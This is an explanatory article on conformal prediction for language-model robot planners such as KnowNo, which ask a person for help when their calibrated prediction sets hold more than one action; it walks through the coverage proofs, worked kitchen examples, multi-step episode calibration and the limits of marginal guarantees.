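# Conformal prediction sets for language-model and robot planners that decide when to ask for help

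## Language-model planners, prediction sets and conformal calibration

A language-model planner turns an instruction in ordinary language into a robot's next action, but such instructions often leave out details. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits both, but microwaving the metal bowl may wreck the microwave or start a fire. A careful person who wasn't sure which bowl was meant would ask. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, provides a rule for when a robot should ask too, with a guarantee about how often the correct action will be among the candidates the robot keeps.

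In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used the example of the two bowls to introduce a planner called KnowNo. KnowNo writes a short list of possible next actions and removes those in which the language model has too little confidence. If exactly one action remains, the planner takes it; otherwise it asks a person. The robot planner in *CoFineLLM* (2025) still uses the same multiple-choice format and the same kind of threshold. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) discusses KnowNo alongside newer systems that can also refuse an instruction.

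Models are uneven at asking for help when they are unsure, though relying on them to do so would be simpler. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of tasks with some information missing, and each had a tool for putting questions to the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Stated confidence is also fairly reliable in some models but not in others, and the fluency of a model's text doesn't show which kind it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 four-way multiple-choice questions and stated a probability of being right each time. Each model's score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25%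 earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, while the best two, at 0.103, were about level with a human volunteer at 0.105.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

To strike out unlikely actions, the planner needs a number for the model's confidence in each. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and attaches a probability to every token in light of those before it. The obvious candidate is therefore the probability of the whole sentence that describes the action, which is a product over its k tokens:

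p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) points out that the likelihood of a sentence shrinks exponentially with its length, since each further token multiplies it by a probability below one. If each token has probability 0.8, a five-token plan scores 0.33 and a ten-token plan scores 0.11, regardless of which plan is right. A common fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, so that long and short sentences become comparable. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this as an ad-hoc solution, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that it can introduce a new bias. The fix in effect assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

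Sentence probabilities are also flawed because the model splits probability between different wordings of the same action, such as "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer after opening it". A sentence may therefore score low only because the same action can be worded in many ways.

Ren and colleagues avoid both problems by turning the choice of plan into a multiple-choice question. A first prompt describes the scene and the instruction, gives a few worked examples from other scenes, and has the model write four candidate options that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. It then gives the model the list in a second prompt that requests the correct letter, and reads off the probability that the next token is A, B, C, D or E. Every answer is one token long, so length no longer affects the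 scores, and after normalisation the five probabilities sum to one. The format also resembles the exam questions in language models' training data. In experiments, scoring letters led to fewer requests for human help than scoring whole sentences.

One of their prompts shows why the fifth option, "an option not listed here", is needed. The robot faces a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the instruction is to put the Coke in "the drawer". The other four options are the top drawer, the bottom drawer, picking up the Coke, and picking up the Pepsi. If the person meant the middle drawer, only the fifth option is correct.

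Many proprietary models no longer give access to letter probabilities. Derner notes that builders then have to construct a confidence score from repeated sampling (asking the question ten times and counting how often each answer appears) or from percentages the model writes in its answer. The guarantee holds whichever of these numbers is used.

### The calibration step and why it works

The planner now has five confidences and needs a cut-off, which conformal prediction calculates from past cases. The builder collects n scenarios, each made up of a scene, an instruction and what the person wanted. The builder then runs the multiple-choice step on every scenario and has someone mark the correct option. These labelled scenarios are the calibration set. Ren and colleagues used 400, and labelling took about an hour and a half when each scenario called for a single decision.

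Each calibration scenario then gets a nonconformity score, which is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A confidence of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the correct option.

The prediction set, which consists of the options that pass the cut-off, should contain the correct option with probability at least 1−ε. This is called coverage. The builder chooses ε, so setting ε = 0.1 gives a coverage target of 90%. All misses count equally, whether the set omits the plastic bowl but includes the metal one, or omits the right shelf for the tea towels.

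Conformal calibration assumes that the n calibration scenarios and the new scenario are exchangeable, meaning that reordering all n+1 of them leaves their joint probability unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists two familiar examples. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those depend on one another. Calibrating a robot in one family's kitchen and then moving it to a restaurant can break exchangeability, because the new scenario comes from a different setting than the others.

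The method, which dates from 2002, is called split conformal prediction because it sets the threshold using data separate from the data that trained the model.

1. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n calibration scenarios and sort the scores from low to high.
2. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest score.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1−q̂.
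4. If exactly one option remains (a singleton), act on it. Otherwise ask.

The first three steps give the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) prove it in half a page, using little more than counting, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

Imagine that the new scenario also had a nonconformity score, worked out from the correct option, which the robot does not know yet. By step 3 the prediction set contains the correct option exactly when this hidden score is no higher than q̂. There are now n+1 scores, n visible and one hidden. Because the scenarios are exchangeable and the same fixed formula produces every score, the scores are exchangeable too. Leave ties aside for a moment. The hidden score is then equally likely to be the lowest of the n+1, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest, and each position has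 probability 1/(n+1). The hidden score is at or below the k-th smallest visible score exactly when it takes one of the k lowest positions. The probability of that is k/(n+1), and since k is (n+1)(1−ε) rounded up,

P(correct option in the set) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−ε.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1) when no scores are tied. Ties can only increase coverage.

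Leaving out the n+1 breaks the guarantee. Suppose there are ten calibration scenarios and the target is 90%. The recipe gives k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score and, by the counting argument, the coverage is 10/11, or about 91%. Using n instead of n+1 gives the ninth smallest score, which would have kept the correct option in nine of the ten scenarios, but the coverage for a new scenario is only 9/11, or about 82%. It falls short because it doesn't account for the possibility that the new scenario scores above all ten.

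The probability in the proof is taken over everything random in the set-up, both the calibration scenarios and the new one. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal coverage. It holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including calibration.

### Nineteen scenarios by hand

Suppose a builder has labelled 19 scenarios and wants 90% coverage. The sorted scores (invented here for the arithmetic) are:

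0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82, 0.93

Here k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.82, so the robot will keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.18. With no ties, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. In the last scenario on the list, the model gave the correct option a confidence of only 0.07, so this threshold would have excluded it.

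Now two new instructions arrive, with both bowls on the counter.

| Option | Confidence after "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | Confidence after "put the bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Open the microwave | 0.03 | 0.04 |
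| An option not listed here | 0.01 | 0.02 |

After the first instruction, only the plastic bowl reaches 0.18, so the prediction set contains one option and the robot proceeds without asking. After the second, both bowls reach the threshold, and the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. The model scored the plastic bowl higher, and choosing it without asking would probably have been right. The robot asks because the 19 earlier scenarios indicate that an option scoring 0.33 is correct too often to discard.

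A smaller ε makes the robot more cautious. With ε = 0.2, k falls to 16, the threshold score is 0.61, and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.39 to stay in the set. The metal bowl drops out, and the robot acts on "the bowl" without asking. With ε = 0.01, k would be ⌈19.8⌉ = 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the recipe sets the threshold to infinity. Every option then stays, and the robot asks every time. With a 99% target, the robot needs at least 99 calibration scenarios before it can do anything without asking.

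The robot acts when only one option passes the cut-off, and that option need not be far above it. If the model gave one option 0.30 and the other four 0.175 each, only the first would pass the 0.18 cut-off, and the robot would act on it despite its low probability. With a good model, the set can instead be empty, which makes the robot ask for help. This would have happened after "put the bowl in the microwave" if calibration had put the cut-off at 0.70, because neither bowl would have passed.

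### What the model's quality changes

The proof does not assume that the model is good, and the counting argument works for any score. Suppose a useless model gives all five options 0.2 in every scenario. Every calibration score is then 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2, and all five options always stay in the set. Coverage is perfect, but the robot asks for help every time. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about scores that are pure noise, which produce random sets of options just large enough to reach the target coverage. A better model produces smaller sets, and so fewer questions, at the same coverage.

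Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, with the older GPT-3.5, which favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B, regardless of what the options were. The robot still met the 85% target because calibration lowered the cut-off, so it asked for help more often.

The same logic applies to systems without a body. *Conf-Gen* (2026) calibrates a chatbot that can ask the user to clarify a question before it answers. A second model rates how ambiguous the question is, and the calibration guarantees, with a probability the builder chooses, that the chatbot has asked for enough clarification.

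A hand-picked threshold has no such backing. The rule "act when the model is at least 90% confident" would keep errors to at most one in ten if stated confidence matched accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. On those questions, the 90% rule would have accepted nearly all the answers, and almost one in five would have been wrong. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy, so the same threshold would have been a better guide to its error rate.

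More elaborate hand-made rules have the same problem. One baseline that Ren and colleagues tested adds options, from most to least confident, until their confidences sum to more than 1−ε. The confidences are not true probabilities, as this rule requires, and the baseline did not reliably hit its target. Another baseline has the model label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain", so the builder cannot set an error level. Any of these rules might do well in a particular kitchen, but the builder would have to test it on labelled scenarios from that kitchen, and could just as well use those scenarios to calibrate.

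## From a covered option to a completed task

Coverage only concerns the list of options that the robot keeps, but the person in the kitchen wants the right bowl in the microwave. Ren and colleagues connect coverage to task completion with a short theorem about a single decision, then extend it to tasks that require several.

### A single decision

The theorem has three premises.

1. With probability at least 1−ε, the prediction set contains the correct option.
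2. If the robot asks, the person picks the correct option when it is in the set and stops the robot when it is not.
3. The robot carries out the chosen action as planned.

The robot therefore completes a new task with probability at least 1−ε. We can show this by sorting the possible outcomes by whether the set contains the correct option and whether the robot asks for help.

| | Exactly one option in the set | Any other number of options |
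|---|---|---|
| The set contains the correct option | The robot acts alone and is right | The robot asks, and the person picks the correct option |
| The set lacks the correct option | The robot acts alone and is wrong | The robot asks, and the person stops it |

Calibration supplies the first premise, that the set contains the correct option with probability at least 1−ε. When it does and the set has only one option, the robot chooses correctly without help. If the set has two or more options, the proof needs the second premise, because only the person can tell which one is correct. By the third premise, a correct choice leads to a completed task. When the correct option is "an option not listed here", the person has to name the missing action as well as pick the letter.

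Under these premises the robot fails exactly when the set lacks the correct option, so the completion rate equals the coverage. Ren and colleagues state the theorem for one fixed calibration set and choose the threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The step from coverage to completion is the same whether coverage is measured for a fixed calibration set or averaged over calibration sets.

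If the second or third premise sometimes fails, its failure rate must be subtracted from the coverage to get the guaranteed completion rate. If the arm drops the bowl in 5% of tasks, 90% coverage guarantees only 85% completion, since every drop might happen in a task where the robot had chosen correctly. In trials in an office kitchen, about 87% of KnowNo's plans were correct but only about 76% of the tasks succeeded.

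The theorem also treats both kinds of failure in the table alike, although one may start a fire and the other leaves a robot idle. With ε = 0.1, a robot meets the guarantee if it takes the wrong action in ten tasks out of 100, or if it never takes a wrong action but people have to stop it in ten tasks out of 100. On harm, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the robot takes a wrong action in at most a share ε of all tasks, as long as people answer as the second premise requires.

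### Several decisions in a row

Most household jobs take more than one decision. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm sorts three toy foods onto two plates according to what a person likes, and the model plans each move after seeing the result of the previous one. One complete run of such a task is called an episode.

Suppose a robot lays out breakfast by choosing a bowl, then a cereal, then a milk. The prompt for the milk mentions the cereal that the robot has just put out, so one decision affects the input to the next. Decisions pooled from all the calibration episodes therefore need not be exchangeable, and the recipe for single decisions may not be valid for them. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), a study of agents that follow written directions through buildings, points out that whole episodes can be exchangeable even when the steps pooled from them are not.

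Even valid coverage at each step would not guarantee the same coverage over a whole task. If ten decisions are independent and each has 90% coverage, all ten are covered only about 35% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that, for language-model agents in general, better calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole run, because later states depend on earlier decisions.

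Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole episodes. Each item in the calibration set is a sequence of scenes with the correct option marked in each, and every scene after the first is the one that results from having acted correctly so far. Labelling 400 such episodes took about four hours. The score for an episode comes from its worst step:

episode's nonconformity score = 1 − (lowest confidence in the correct option at any step)

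Each episode now contributes a single score, no matter how much its steps depend on one another. If the n calibration episodes and the new episode are exchangeable, so are their n+1 scores, and the counting argument for single decisions still applies. It gives a threshold q̂ such that, with probability at least 1−ε, the correct option has a confidence of at least 1−q̂ at every step of the new episode.

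There is a practical snag. Calibration works with complete sequences, but the robot has to choose a bowl before it has seen the scene in which it will choose a milk. It needs a rule that uses only what it knows so far, and the minimum provides one. Take any sequence of T options, one per step, with confidences p₁, …, p_T. Then

the sequence passes ⇔ min(p₁, …, p_T) ≥ 1−q̂
⇔ p_t ≥ 1−q̂ at every step t
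⇔ each option is in the prediction set for its own step.

The middle line holds because the smallest of several numbers reaches a given level exactly when all of them do. So the robot can apply the same cut-off, 1−q̂, to each step as it arrives, and the sequences it could build from its step-by-step sets are exactly those that pass as a whole. This would not work with an average, because a cereal with a confidence of 0.1 might then pass or fail depending on the model's confidence in a milk, which isn't available yet.

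Other robotics research also calibrates on exchangeable episodes instead of dependent steps. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a failure detector for a two-armed robot takes the highest warning score in each episode and sets its threshold from normal episodes alone. This limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that checks a robot's possible actions several times during a task. It uses a conservative score that penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option.

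### What happens after a wrong action

The calibration episodes include only scenes that result from correct actions. If the real robot takes out the wrong cereal, its next prompt describes a kind of scene that calibration never included, so the guarantee may seem to no longer apply.

A wrong action doesn't break the guarantee, because the episode already counts as a failure. Each real episode has an ideal counterpart with the same kitchen and instruction but the correct action at every step. The ideal episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so with probability at least 1−ε its prediction sets contain the correct option at every step. When they do, the real robot, which starts in the same scene as the ideal one, also has the correct option in its first set and takes the correct action, either alone or with help. This brings it to the same second scene as the ideal robot, and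 the same reasoning applies at every later step. The real episode is therefore identical to the ideal one, and it succeeds.

Now suppose that at least one of the ideal episode's sets lacks the correct option, which happens with probability at most ε. The real and ideal episodes match until the first such step, where the real robot acts wrongly or the person stops it. Each episode counts as at most one failure, so this case adds at most ε to the failure probability, whatever the robot does afterwards.

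Ren and colleagues present the argument as three cases. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) adapts it to teams of robots and adds that a wrong answer from the person also leads to scenes unlike those in the calibration set. ε does not include this kind of failure, because the correct option was in the set and the person did not choose it. The argument therefore requires that the person answer correctly at every step where the robot asks.

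The bound still holds after a wrong action only because it counts failed episodes, not the mistakes within them. After the robot's first mistake, no coverage guarantee applies to the remaining steps, and the robot may keep acting without asking for help on singleton sets that are all wrong. An episode with one harmless mistake counts the same as one in which the mistake leads to a series of damaging actions.

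### A three-step example

Suppose the builder labels 29 breakfast episodes and wants 90% coverage over the whole episode. The table shows the model's confidence in the correct option for the five episodes where that confidence dropped lowest. In the other 24 episodes, it never fell below 0.50. These values are invented, as before.

| Episode | Bowl | Cereal | Milk | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
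| A | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Here k = ⌈30 × 0.9⌉ = 27, so the threshold is the 27th smallest of the 29 episode scores, or the third largest, which is episode C's score of 0.80. The robot therefore keeps every option with confidence of at least 0.20 at every step, and coverage over the whole episode is 27/30, or 90%.

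An older approach calibrates each step separately. It relies on the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the errors are dependent. If the steps for the bowl, the cereal and the milk each have a miss rate of at most ε/3, the whole episode has a miss rate of at most ε. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves coverage over a whole run both by the union bound and by the worst step.

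With an equal split, each step has a target of about 96.7%, and k = ⌈30 × (1 − 0.1/3)⌉ = 29. The threshold for each step is then its largest score, so the cut-off is the lowest confidence in its column: 0.45 for the bowl, 0.06 for the cereal and 0.11 for the milk. On a new morning, every option other than the top two has a confidence below 0.05.

| Step | Most likely option | Runner-up | Worst-step rule | Equal split |
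|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Blue bowl, 0.70 | White bowl, 0.24 | Asks | Acts |
| Cereal | Cornflakes, 0.81 | Muesli, 0.09 | Acts | Asks |
| Milk | Oat milk, 0.82 | Cow's milk, 0.12 | Acts | Asks |

Both rules guarantee 90%, but the robot asks once under the worst-step rule and twice under the equal split. The equal split also needs at least 29 calibration episodes, while the worst-step rule needs only nine. With 28 episodes instead of 29, the equal split's thresholds would all have been infinite and the robot would have asked at every step.

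Under the worst-step rule, the robot asks about a white bowl that it could have ruled out. The model is good at choosing bowls, but the shared cut-off has to be low enough for its worse record with cereal and milk. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, address this problem for predictions of where a pedestrian will walk. They multiply the error at each time step by a weight before taking the maximum, because errors usually grow with time and the last step would otherwise dominate the maximum and make the regions for early steps needlessly large. They choose the weights on one part of the data and calibrate on another, so the scoring formula is fixed before calibration begins. Each step then gets its own cut-off, and the guarantee still covers the whole path. Their regions for pedestrian paths and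 the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet were much smaller than those from the union bound.

### Longer tasks

A longer task has more chances for a bad step, so it needs a lower cut-off. To isolate the effect of length, suppose that at each step the model's confidence in the correct option falls below c with probability c², independently of the other steps, which makes its average confidence two thirds. With a cut-off of c, the prediction sets include the correct option at all T steps with probability (1−c²)^T. Setting this probability to 90% gives the worst-step cut-offs below, and setting c² = 0.1/T gives those for the equal split.

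| Steps | Cut-off, worst-step rule | Cut-off, equal split | Fewest calibration episodes for the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 499 |

For a single decision, at most three options can reach the cut-off, because if four did, their confidences would add up to more than 100%. In a 50-step task, the cut-off is low enough that the robot asks for help even when the model gives one option 90% confidence and two others 5% each.

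The two rules give almost the same cut-offs here, so the fall comes from requiring 90% over the whole episode, not from the choice of rule. The rules differ when steps within an episode resemble each other. At the extreme, a muddled instruction might leave the model with the same confidence in the correct option at every step. The worst-step cut-off would then stay at 0.316 for a task of any length, while the equal-split cut-off would fall exactly as in the table. Real tasks probably lie between this extreme and the case in the table.

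Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured how much the equal split wastes in one such case. A language model first classified network traffic and then identified the variant of any attack. Cases that were hard at one stage tended to be hard at the other (average correlation 0.30). The equal split targeted 90% coverage over both stages and achieved 92.7% on average, so the waste was small with only two stages.

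Li also notes that the worst-step rule can't be used when different vendors supply the stages and release only their error rates or a log of passes and fails, because nobody can then compute a maximum score. The union bound still works. Multiplying the coverages of three stages at 96.7% would give 0.967³, or 90.4%. This is valid if each stage has its stated coverage among the cases in which all earlier stages were covered. Ordinary conformal calibration provides only the weaker property of coverage over all cases.

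Questions also accumulate over an episode. The planner in *CoFineLLM* chooses among six actions at each step in a simulated grid world and uses the worst-step score. With a 95% target and training designed to shrink the prediction sets, it asked at only 9.7% of steps, but just under half of its episodes finished without a question. Before this training, its prediction sets contained all six actions at every step.

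Using a team of robots also lengthens the sequence. In Wang and colleagues' method, the robots choose one after another, each given the earlier choices, and every choice counts as a step. Three robots acting ten times each make a sequence of 30 decisions, and one threshold applies to all of them. Scoring each robot's options separately takes much less computation than scoring joint actions. If each robot has ten possible actions, the model scores 30 options per round instead of 1,000 combinations. The person can also see which robot's choice is uncertain.

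Before asking a person for help, Wang and colleagues' robots may choose again in a different order, in case this leaves only one option in every prediction set. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect coverage, because the order can also vary in the calibration episodes. But calibration uses orders drawn at random, while the robots keep drawing until they find an order that lets them act. This selection could favour orders under which the model is confidently wrong, and the proof for a random order does not rule that out.

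### Calibrating over routes of different lengths

A navigating agent has routes of different lengths, and the number of available moves changes from one place to the next. ENCP, or episode-normalised conformal prediction, is Feliren and colleagues' version of episode calibration for this setting. Like KnowNo, it reduces each episode to its worst step, so that a route of five moves and a route of fifteen each contribute one score. It also adjusts the score at each step by dividing it by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the agent's highest confidence in any move at that step. With one minus confidence as the basic score, the agent keeps every move whose confidence is at least

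1 − q̂(2 − p_max).

Suppose q̂ is 0.5. If the agent's top-ranked move has a confidence of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.45. If that move's confidence is only 0.4, the cut-off drops to 0.20, and more moves stay in the set. The builder fixes this formula before calibration, so the episode scores remain exchangeable and the usual proof still applies. If no move passes the cut-off, the agent uses its top-ranked move, whereas KnowNo would ask for help.

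Feliren and colleagues compared ENCP with calibration on pooled steps, using four navigation models and two benchmarks, R2R and REVERIE. They calibrated on buildings from the models' training data and tested on new ones. On R2R with a 90% target, pooled calibration covered the correct move at 85% to 89% of steps, while ENCP covered it at 94% to 99%. The higher coverage came with larger sets. For the model DUET, with one minus confidence as the basic score, sets averaged 2.6 moves with pooled calibration and 6.7 with ENCP.

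At a 70% target, pooled calibration left DUET with only about one move per set, and that move was correct 61% of the time. This happened because many steps on a route are easy, meaning the way on is obvious and the correct move scores close to zero. When easy steps make up most of the pooled calibration set, the threshold is also close to zero, and each set keeps only the model's top-ranked move. An episode's score is near zero only if every step was easy, which is much rarer.

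This comparison makes ENCP look somewhat better than it is because it reports the share of covered steps. ENCP aims to cover entire routes, which gives its step coverage a margin when new buildings make the models less accurate. When Feliren and colleagues split the episodes of a single pool at random 300 times, so that calibration and test episodes were exchangeable, average route coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. But when they calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on new ones, route coverage stayed above the target in only one of six combinations of model and benchmark.

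In a simulation on R2R, DUET could ask for help and always received the correct move when it did. Without help, it reached its destination on 71.2% of routes. Asking whenever the prediction set had more than eight moves raised this to 91.1%, with a question rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever the set did not contain exactly one move raised it to 98.8%, with a question rate of 68.7%.

Feliren and colleagues do not claim that their coverage theorem applies to these assisted routes. KnowNo's theorem does apply to assisted episodes, because its calibration episodes follow the correct actions, so correct help keeps the robot in the kinds of scene it was calibrated on. ENCP's calibration episodes come from an agent travelling without help, wrong turns included, and help takes the agent to places it would not otherwise have reached. Also, an agent that asks for help only when its set has more than eight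 moves will choose alone from a set of two to eight, and coverage doesn't ensure that it picks the right one.

### Whether the sets are as small as possible

Ren and colleagues also claim in their theorems that the prediction sets are, on average, as small as any method with the same coverage could make them. This claim assumes that the model's confidence in each option is the true probability that the option is correct, which is a much stronger assumption than the completion guarantee needs.

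The result comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016), which proves it using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical test for a given error rate. Each option that the robot keeps adds one to the size of the set and adds its true probability to the coverage. The robot therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest options by keeping the most probable ones, in whichever scenarios they occur. A single cut-off does this if the probabilities are true.

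Suppose that vague and clear instructions are equally common and that each instruction has two possible readings. The readings are correct 60% and 40% of the time for vague instructions, and 95% and 5% of the time for clear ones. A planner that uses these probabilities can keep both readings of the vague instructions and only the likelier reading of the clear ones. Its coverage is then 97.5%, its sets have 1.5 options on average, and it asks for help only with the vague instructions.

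Another model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to the two readings of a vague instruction, and 70% and 30% to the two readings of a clear one. Any cut-off low enough to keep the 10% reading of the vague instruction also keeps the 30% reading of the clear one. A higher cut-off gives at most 80% coverage. To reach 90% coverage, this robot has to keep both readings of every instruction and ask for help every time.

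Both robots satisfy the completion theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, without further assumptions about the model, the limit on how far coverage can exceed its target does not directly limit the size of the sets. Ren and colleagues suggest that treating a large language model's probabilities as true may be a good approximation, but GPT-3.5's bias towards certain letters shows that this approximation can fail.

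Keeping sets small also doesn't necessarily minimise the number of questions a busy person has to answer. A robot whose sets contain one and three options in two scenarios asks once, while a robot whose sets contain two options each asks twice, though both average two options per set. Ren and colleagues define minimal help as showing the person the fewest options, and leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

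In tasks with several steps, KnowNo can rank sequences wrongly even if the confidence at each step is exactly right. It scores a sequence by its lowest step confidence, but the probability that the whole sequence is correct is the product of the step probabilities, each given the steps before it. For example, a two-step sequence with probabilities 0.6 and 0.6 has a 0.36 chance of being correct, while one with probabilities 0.5 and 1 has a 0.50 chance. KnowNo ranks the first higher because its lowest probability is 0.6 rather than 0.5. A cut-off on the product would give smaller sets of sequences, but the robot could not apply it one step at a time without knowing the confidences of later steps.

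## What an average guarantee says about one case or one kind of case

The coverage guarantee averages over many calibration sets and many new cases. But the owner of a kitchen robot has one robot with one threshold, and may care most about the few requests that could start a fire. The table lists narrower kinds of coverage that this owner would like to know, where D is the calibration set, X the scene and instruction, Y the correct option and C(X) the prediction set.

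| Kind of coverage | Probability | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y in C(X)) | All calibration sets and all new cases |
| Given the calibration set | P(Y in C(X), given D) | All new cases |
| Within a group G | P(Y in C(X), given X in G) | All calibration sets and all new cases of that kind |
| For one input x | P(Y in C(X), given X = x) | All calibration sets and everything a person might mean by x |

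The method from the first section guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage on average over all cases and not for any particular case or kind of case. The same is true in tasks with several decisions, where each case is a whole episode.

### The luck of the calibration draw

A calibration set may by chance contain too many easy scenarios. Its nonconformity scores are then too low, the cut-off on confidence is too high, and the robot discards the correct option more often than it should. Marginal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so sets that give too little coverage are balanced by sets that give more. But if a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the same threshold to 10,000 kitchens, a poor calibration set lowers coverage in all of them. Ren and colleagues point out that relying on marginal coverage for each new case would require a fresh calibration set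 every time.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction copes well with this problem if the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. To see why, replace each score by its percentile, meaning the share of all possible scenarios that score no higher. If there are no ties, the percentiles of random scenarios spread evenly between 0 and 1, however good or bad the model is. The robot's true coverage is therefore the percentile of its threshold, the k-th smallest calibration score, and has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1:

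coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with mean k/(n+1).

As before, ties can only push coverage up. The chance that coverage falls below some level c is the chance that at least k of the n random numbers fall below c, which is an ordinary binomial probability. For the 19 scenarios worked by hand earlier, k was 18, and

P(coverage < c) = 19c¹⁸(1−c) + c¹⁹.

The probability that coverage falls below c is 8.3% for c = 0.8 and 1.0% for c = 0.7. About one in twelve builders who followed that procedure, aiming for 90% coverage, would end up with a robot whose coverage was below 80%.

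KnowNo's calibration sets have 400 scenarios, so coverage depends less on which scenarios happen to be drawn. With ε = 0.15, k is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341, and coverage follows a Beta(341, 60) distribution, with a mean of 85.0% and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. In the worst 1% of draws, coverage is below about 80.6%.

Ren and colleagues want coverage of at least 85% in 99% of calibration draws, so they calibrate at a stricter level. The builder picks the smallest k whose Beta distribution has its 1% point at or above 0.85. That point is about 84.8% for the 356th smallest score and about 85.1% for the 357th, so the threshold moves from the 341st score to the 357th. This corresponds to calibrating with ε at about 0.11, and it raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89.0%. Guarding against a bad draw therefore takes four points of extra average coverage, which makes the prediction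 sets larger. More calibration data reduces the extra coverage needed, but slowly, because the spread halves only when the calibration set quadruples. With 1,600 scenarios, average coverage of about 87% would be enough.

This result requires more than exchangeability, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. Suppose a builder randomly draws 19 scenarios from a fixed pool of 20 for calibration, and the robot then faces the one left over. The 20 draws are exchangeable, so marginal coverage is still 90%. But the 19 calibration scenarios determine which one remains, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the prediction set contains the remaining scenario's correct option.

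### How easy requests can hide dangerous ones

A guarantee for the particular calibration set drawn still averages over new cases. Suppose that 90% of requests are ordinary and 10% are hazardous, and that a robot covers the ordinary ones at 99% and the hazardous ones at 59%. Out of 1,000 requests, it misses the correct option in 9 of the 900 ordinary ones and 41 of the 100 hazardous ones. The robot therefore meets a 95% coverage target, even though 41 of its 50 misses involve hazardous requests.

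It could be worse. If a group makes up a share π of all cases, every miss the guarantee allows might fall inside it, so all that follows for the group is

coverage within the group ≥ 1 − ε/π.

For a tenth of requests and a 95% target, this floor is 50%. For a group no larger than ε, the floor is zero.

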